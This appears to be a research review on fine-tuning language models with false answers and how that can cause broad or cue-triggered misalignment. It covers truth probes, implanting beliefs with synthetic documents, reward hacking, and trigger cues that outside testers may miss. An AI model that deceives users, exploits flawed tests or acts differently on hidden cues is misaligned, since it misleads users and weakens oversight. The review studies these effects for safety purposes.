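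With the training instruction present, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers to the general questions 21.6% of the time after training on false trivia answers written by another model, and 11.6% of the time after training on false answers it had written itself. The instruction alone can cause a little misalignment in untrained models, so the researchers also tried a longer one that caused none. With that instruction, the rate for DeepSeek-V3.1 was 18.4% after training on another model's answers and 2.1% after training on its own. For Qwen3-32B, the rates were 16.1% and 15.1%, so training a model on its own answers does not reliably reduce misalignment.

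Falsehoods to which a model already assigns a fairly high probability seem to do less harm. Dubiński and colleagues ranked false trivia answers by the probability the model assigned them before training. When the instruction was included in training, DeepSeek's misalignment rate was 0.2% with the most probable answers and 8.7% with much less probable ones. A developer might therefore do better to have the model write its own plausible falsehoods, as Mekala and colleagues did for unlearning, than to take them from elsewhere.

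Giving a reason for bad behaviour in the training data doesn't always limit the behaviour to prompts that contain that reason. GPT-4.1 trained on insecure code with an instruction to be malicious later gave misaligned answers even when told to be honest or truth-seeking. Models trained on insecure code that users had requested for teaching were also less safe than they had seemed, because an innocent reason can itself become a cue for misaligned answers. When general questions came with a note about preparing a class, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time, though GPT-4o did so only 0.3% of the time.

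If a model is trained to give false answers about toxins, mentioning a toxin could trigger conditional misalignment that extends beyond the false answers the developer intended. A student who asks how to comfort a poisoned patient's family, or whether to report a colleague's mistake, might receive cruel or deceptive advice because the conversation mentions poisoning. Vaugrante and colleagues found that training models on false trivia made their responses more toxic, which suggests that the harm can go beyond factual errors. Nobody has yet tested this with a hazardous topic.

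Standard honesty tests would probably miss the problem, because few of their questions mention toxins. A developer could ask each general question twice, once plainly and once in a setting that resembles the false training data. For example, one version might ask for advice on a dispute with a landlord, and the other might set the same dispute at a toxicology laboratory. The original model should answer both versions too, since the second might be harder or more likely to draw a refusal even without the false training. Harmful replies may be rare, so the developer would need to sample many answers to each question.

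The developer knows which topic to mention when testing the model, but outside testers may not, especially if the developer keeps the false facts secret. Dubiński and colleagues warn that people who don't know the training data are unlikely to guess the right cues, and that trying every possible cue may be impractical. Keeping the restricted topic secret would therefore make it harder for others to check whether the model is honest on other topics.

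## Why stating a falsehood and believing it have different effects

A model that names the wrong antidote may still represent the right one, so that its answer contradicts what it knows, or it may have lost the right answer and simply be mistaken. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues found that models behave worse on unrelated subjects in the first case.

### From slightly wrong to absurd

Villegas-Suarez and colleagues collected questions about school mathematics, trivia, cooking and the rules of sports. They had a model write a wrong answer to each question and then rewrite it three times, making it more wrong each time. A second model rated every answer for wrongness from 1 to 10, and the researchers sorted the answers into five levels. Asked where to see the Eiffel Tower, one model answered Madrid at the lowest level, London at the third, and "floating in the Gulf of Mexico" at the highest.

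They trained copies of Qwen3.6-27B, a chat model with 27 billion parameters, on one level of one subject at a time, and trained control copies on correct answers. They then tested the copies on prompts unrelated to the training, using the general questions that Jan Betley and colleagues had used to study emergent misalignment and a set of tests for concerning behaviour from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI).

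In mathematics, the share of misaligned answers to the Betley questions rose from 4% at the lowest level to over 60% at the highest. In all four subjects, models became more misaligned when the original model had given the training answers a lower probability relative to the correct ones. The correlation was stronger than 0.8 on the Betley questions and 0.7 on the AISI tests.

The misaligned models' MMLU scores mostly matched those of the controls, so the models had not simply broken down. The exception was trivia, where scores fell slightly, to 68.9%, at some levels of wrongness, but the drop did not grow as wrongness increased. Some of the models trained on cooking also became a little worse at following instructions.

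### Surviving belief

Absurd answers differ from plausible ones in many ways, so Villegas-Suarez and colleagues next trained models on one false claim at a time. They started with 20 facts and kept the 12 that the original model clearly represented as true. For each fact they prepared 120 prompts, such as requests for a short explainer or for help planning a weekend in Paris. The model wrote answers that relied on the false claim, and the researchers trained it on those answers.

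They then used a truth probe to score true and false statements about the fact. They define surviving belief as

surviving belief = (average score of true statements − average score of false statements) / spread of scores on unrelated prompts

The spread is the standard deviation, and dividing by it makes different facts comparable.

Suppose that before training, statements naming the right antidote score 2.0 on average, statements naming the wrong one score 0.5, and the spread is 0.5. The model's belief before training is then (2.0 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 3. If the averages after training were 1.6 and 0.8, with the same spread, the surviving belief would be 1.6. The model would write the wrong antidote but still represent the right one as more likely to be true. If the averages were instead 0.9 and 1.3, the surviving belief would be −0.8, and the model would represent the wrong antidote as more likely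 to be true.

All 12 trained models asserted their false claim when asked new questions, so a user could not have told which of them still represented the truth. But the models with more surviving belief in the truth were more misaligned, with a correlation of 0.96 on the Betley questions and 0.77 on the AISI tests. One model, trained on a false claim about Pluto, was more misaligned than its surviving belief predicted. The paper also gives the 0.96 figure for a comparison that excludes the Pluto model, so the correlation reported for the Betley questions may exclude it too.

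Twelve facts are also a small sample. By the usual approximation, a correlation of 0.77 across 12 points is compatible with a true value from about 0.35 to 0.93.

### An instruction to be wrong or a story to believe

The researchers produced those training answers by instructing the model to answer questions on the topic incorrectly, base its answers on the false claim, and never acknowledge that the claim was false. They deleted this instruction before training, so the training data contained only questions and answers.

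The researchers also made a second set of answers for each fact. This time the prompt described a world in which the claim was true, along with its consequences, and told the model that it knew the claim was true. They again deleted the prompt. Both sets asserted the same falsehood at similar length, but the second came from a coherent story.

The coherent story caused less misalignment than the instructed version for 11 of the 12 facts. The exception was a claim about mitochondria, where the two versions scored the same on the AISI tests, though the instructed version was still worse on the Betley questions. The difference was largest for Pluto, mitochondria and the largest ocean, and almost disappeared for some news events. Most models trained on the coherent story had a surviving belief below zero, meaning that the false claim now scored higher than the true one.

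A developer who wants a model to give false answers about a toxin might therefore harm its honesty less by writing one consistent false account than by asking for wrong answers.

Developers would have to test the model after training to find out which version was more harmful, because they could not see this by reading the training data. Llama Guard, a safety filter, flagged at most 2.2% of the answers in any false-fact dataset, and a GPT-4o judge flagged at most 1.2%. Both flagged over 75% of the answers in datasets of bad medical and financial advice.

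### Whether disbelief causes the misalignment

Most of this evidence is correlational. The comparison between the instruction and the story is closer to a causal test, because the researchers controlled which version each model learned from. But the two versions differ in more than how much the model believes them. A simple word-count classifier told the two sets of answers apart 89.3% of the time when it had seen examples about the same facts. An internal measure of sycophancy (eagerness to please) was also higher for the instructed answers on all seven facts examined. The instructed answers may carry traces of the deleted instruction that affect behaviour directly. Misalignment also rose more slowly with surviving belief after training on the coherent story, so belief can't be the only factor.

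The five levels of wrongness have a similar problem. Someone who says the Eiffel Tower is in Madrid may be confused, but someone who says it floats in the Gulf of Mexico is joking or lying. If training strengthens whichever character would give the answers in the training data, absurd answers would favour a dishonest character, whether or not the model still represents the truth about each question.

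The probe results from the two experiments are also hard to reconcile. In the single-fact experiment, the probe still clearly separated truth from falsehood in the most misaligned models. In the five-level experiment, the more wrong the training answers were, the less the probe could separate answers of that kind from true ones, yet misalignment rose. The models still assigned higher multiple-choice probabilities to the truth, and Villegas-Suarez and colleagues interpret this mismatch with the probe as a sign of internal inconsistency. They may be right, but the theory is difficult to test if either a high or a low probe score can count as inconsistency.

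It also seems to conflict with the earlier finding that subtly wrong advice misaligned GPT-4o slightly more than obviously wrong advice, though the scoring may explain part of that difference. Both kinds of advice were harmful, so harm may have mattered more than disbelief. Or GPT-4o may have given the subtle errors as little probability as the obvious ones, in which case the two datasets hardly differed in how plausible they were to the model. A capable model might assign a low probability to a wrong temperature that would fool a chemist, so a developer would need to measure the probability the model gives each false answer instead of relying on human judgement.

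*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* offers another way to test the theory. The paper trained Llama 3.3 70B on 300 replies in the voice of a historical figure such as Darwin, and repeated this for 15 figures and character types. The models asserted outdated claims but still represented them as false, and stood by them only 14% of the time when challenged. If stating disbelieved claims is enough to misalign a model, these models should do badly on the Betley questions. If they do well, it may be because playing a known character gives them an innocent reason to state falsehoods.

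A more direct test would keep the false answers the same and vary only whether the model believes them. A developer could teach one copy of a model the false account through documents, then train both that copy and an untouched one on the same questions and false answers. If disbelief causes misalignment, the copy that believed the account should end up less misaligned than the other.

Jose and Stastny (2026) ran a related experiment in *Shallow Beliefs*, with poor results. They studied reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in a task instead of doing it properly. Models that learn to do this can become broadly misaligned. Jose and Stastny trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that described reward hacking as acceptable because it helps developers find flaws. Afterwards the model spoke well of reward hacking and maintained this view in debates. They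 then trained it on 103 coding problems with faulty tests until it exploited the flaws almost every time.

The documents did not protect the model. Its combined misalignment score ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 in the four training runs with the documents, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 in the five runs without them. Putting the same idea in the prompt during the coding training prevented the misalignment.

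Jose and Stastny suggest that the documents changed what the model said about reward hacking without breaking the older association between reward hacking and bad behaviour. When they used documents to create a new association, between reward hacking and a particular style of ethical reasoning, it did carry over into later behaviour. Their main experiment concerned whether a kind of conduct is acceptable, which may be harder to change than a fact about an antidote. They also judged belief by the model's replies, so the model may have kept much of its old belief, which a probe would have detected. Either way, a model can pass conversational tests of belief and still become misaligned.

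This makes it risky to assume that synthetic document fine-tuning would work as well as the coherent story. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues used only LoRA on question-answer pairs, not synthetic documents. They also did not train a model to deflect questions or withhold information, so their results provide little evidence about vague substitute answers.

### Which falsehoods a model comes to believe

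Slocum and colleagues had earlier measured how deeply Llama 3.3 70B absorbed 24 false claims. They checked whether the model used a claim in related tasks, whether it defended the claim when challenged, and whether its activations for the claim resembled those for true statements. They implanted the claims in three ways, using a persuasive prompt, direct editing of the weights that store a fact, or fine-tuning on 40,000 synthetic documents mixed with as many ordinary web pages, and compared the results.

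Direct editing often taught the model one detail of a claim but not its implications. A persuasive prompt made the model use the claim widely, but the model often abandoned it when challenged. Training on synthetic documents worked best. The model usually kept to the claim even when told that it had just been trained on something false and should rely on common sense, or when another model argued against the claim over four turns. In a separate test, longer reasoning did not consistently weaken the false beliefs of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model.

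Success depended on how plausible the claim was. The last column below comes from a stricter test on an eight-billion-parameter model. The researchers implanted 20 true and 20 false claims through documents, then trained probes to find the false ones.

| Kind of claim | Example | Under challenge | Stricter probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Held up | Missed all the false claims |
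| Plausible but false earlier event | A golfer turned down a rival league in 2022 | Held up | Missed three of five |
| Subtle technical falsehood | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Mostly held up | Found the false claims |
| Obvious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Often gave way | Found the false claims |

Slocum and colleagues suspect that the stricter probe partly picked up the documents' odd wording and not only disbelief.

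A false detail about making an obscure toxin is probably a subtle technical falsehood, which a model can absorb fairly well. A false claim about a famous antidote would be harder to implant, so the developer might get a model that states the falsehood while still representing the truth. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues associate that condition with misalignment.

### How much to trust a measurement of belief

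Researchers use probes to judge whether a belief has survived, and probes can mislead. In experiments by Slocum and colleagues, a persuasive prompt caused an ordinary truth probe to classify false claims as true, although the model often gave them up when challenged. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, the correlation between a statement's probe score and whether the model would defend it was only 0.21.

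Training can also change activations in ways that have nothing to do with truth. In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, Zolfaghari (2026) trained matching models on either correct or incorrect answers and fitted probes to distinguish the models by their activations. The probes were almost perfectly accurate, but LoRA left a strong trace in the activations whatever the training data contained. When Zolfaghari reworded the questions, the probes' performance fell almost to chance. Measuring surviving belief avoids part of this problem because it compares true and false statements within the same model, where the trace of LoRA should affect both. Testers should still check that the result holds across different wordings.

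Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found that the pattern of activations marking truth varied between layers, between factual and reasoning tasks, and with the instructions in the prompt. A gap between what a model represents and what it answers can also occur without any training on falsehoods. *Represented but misread* (2026) found that probes perfectly separated true and false negated statements in two models before chat training, but the models' answers did not reliably reflect the difference until ordinary fine-tuning improved them.

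Even a reliable measure of what a model believes wouldn't show that it intends to deceive. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) gives the example of a model trained to answer wrongly whenever the user is called Alice. The model may have learned only to respond to the name, without trying to make Alice believe anything. A model trained to give false answers about toxins could likewise be responding only to the word "toxin". A student who asked it about toxins would still be misled, but there would be less reason to expect it to lie about unrelated subjects such as contracts.

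### Whether truth has one direction or many

The weights of a truth probe define a direction in a model's activations that separates true statements from false ones. If the model uses the same direction for all subjects, training it to state falsehoods about toxins could disturb how it handles truth in every subject, but if each subject has its own direction, the damage might be limited to toxins.

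Models seem to have both general truth directions and directions specific to one domain. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, tested probes on definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. A probe trained on one of these usually worked on the others, but did little better than chance at detecting sycophantic lies, in which a model changes its answer to agree with the user. A probe trained on all the datasets together worked on all of them, including the sycophantic lies, so a general direction exists. After removing the general directions, the researchers could still find others that worked in only one domain.

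Ying and colleagues then added these directions to the activations of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model as it answered factual questions. Most of the domain-specific directions made the model favour correct answers slightly more, while the general direction made it favour them slightly less. Domain-specific directions may therefore have more influence than the general one on which facts a model states, which would help keep false answers about toxins from spreading to other topics. But the effects were small, and the researchers did not train a model on falsehoods in one domain to see which directions changed.

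Other experiments suggest that narrow training can affect a broad direction in a model's activations. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) made a model unlearn hazardous knowledge by moving its activations along a direction associated with truth. This also raised the score of Zephyr 7B, a small chat model, on TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions by 6.6 points. A variant that worked against the truth direction lowered the score by 14 points. The direction came from other TruthfulQA questions, so the effect on honesty in general could be smaller.

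*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* measured how far training moved false statements on a scale where the average false statement is 0 and the average true one is 1. Training Llama 3.3 70B on bad medical advice raised statements that denied historical atrocities or praised those responsible by 0.28, but barely moved neutral false statements. Training the model to play a historical figure raised the outdated claims of that figure's time by only 0.05.

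The change extended beyond medicine and was concentrated in harmful claims. Training had made some harmful falsehoods look truer in the model's internal representations, which complicates the idea that a misaligned model represents the truth internally and merely outputs something else.

The evidence for a general loss of truthfulness is weaker. In *What happens when you train models on false facts*, training on synthetic documents about one false claim made a probe worse at separating plainly true statements from plainly false ones. In an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, the gap between the probe's average scores for the two groups fell from 0.88 to between 0.67 and 0.78, depending on the claim. Training on two sets of ordinary conversations left the gap almost unchanged, but training on mathematics reduced it to 0.75, so unfamiliar text may be enough to cause the drop. The test also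 used only 40 statements.

### What a believed falsehood could do to related knowledge

Making a model believe a false account, rather than only state it, may reduce dishonesty but do more damage to the model's knowledge of related topics. A model that only states the account might repeat it when asked about the restricted toxin and otherwise reason from the truth. If the model believes the account, it might also use it to work out how to treat the related toxin.

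Implanted beliefs can affect a model's answers on indirectly related tasks. Slocum and colleagues trained a model to believe that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, then tested it on tasks such as writing code for a smart oven and estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. False claims often influenced such answers in models trained on synthetic documents. A false law of gravity even affected a model's estimate of the chance of finding planets around other stars.

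Smaller models give mixed results. In *What happens when you train models on false facts*, the researcher measured how probable a model rated 20 statements that would be more likely if the false claim were true:

| False claim | Change in related statements, 3-billion-parameter model | Change in related statements, 8-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong instructions for baking cakes | +0.27 | −0.02 |
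| Discovery of a new dwarf planet | +0.05 | −0.06 |
| Mathematics depends on location | +0.10 | +0.16 |

The larger model learned the false baking instructions but did not become more likely to accept claims that followed from them. Its ratings of unrelated statements also changed less than the smaller model's. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* likewise reports that synthetic documents about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis changed a model's answers to direct questions but not to loosely related ones.

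In this trade-off, the effect on related knowledge is much less certain than the effect on misalignment. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues measured the effect on misalignment by comparing two ways of teaching the same 12 falsehoods. Slocum and colleagues measured whether a model drew conclusions from a false claim, not how many nearby true facts it lost. None of these experiments tested whether a believed falsehood damages more neighbouring knowledge than a disbelieved one. Researchers could test this by asking both versions of the 12 models about facts at increasing distances from the false claim.

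A developer might be able to limit the spread by including in the false story which related facts stay the same. Slocum and colleagues use the description behind their documents partly to specify what else changes. If gravity follows a different law, for example, the description can explain why a year on Earth is still the same length. A description of the restricted toxin could similarly include the correct treatment for the related one and a reason why the two differ. The researchers did not test how well such details protect neighbouring facts.

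Mixing ordinary text into the training data may also limit how far a model comes to believe a falsehood it is trained to state. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) found that training on a narrow topic, including false facts, shifted a model's activations even at the start of unrelated web pages. Another model could use these shifts to work out what the training had been about. Adding unrelated text to the training data removed most of the shift, but in some cases the model then learned the intended material less well. If a model learned a false account of a toxin less well for this reason, it might keep more of its belief in the truth while still giving the false answer.
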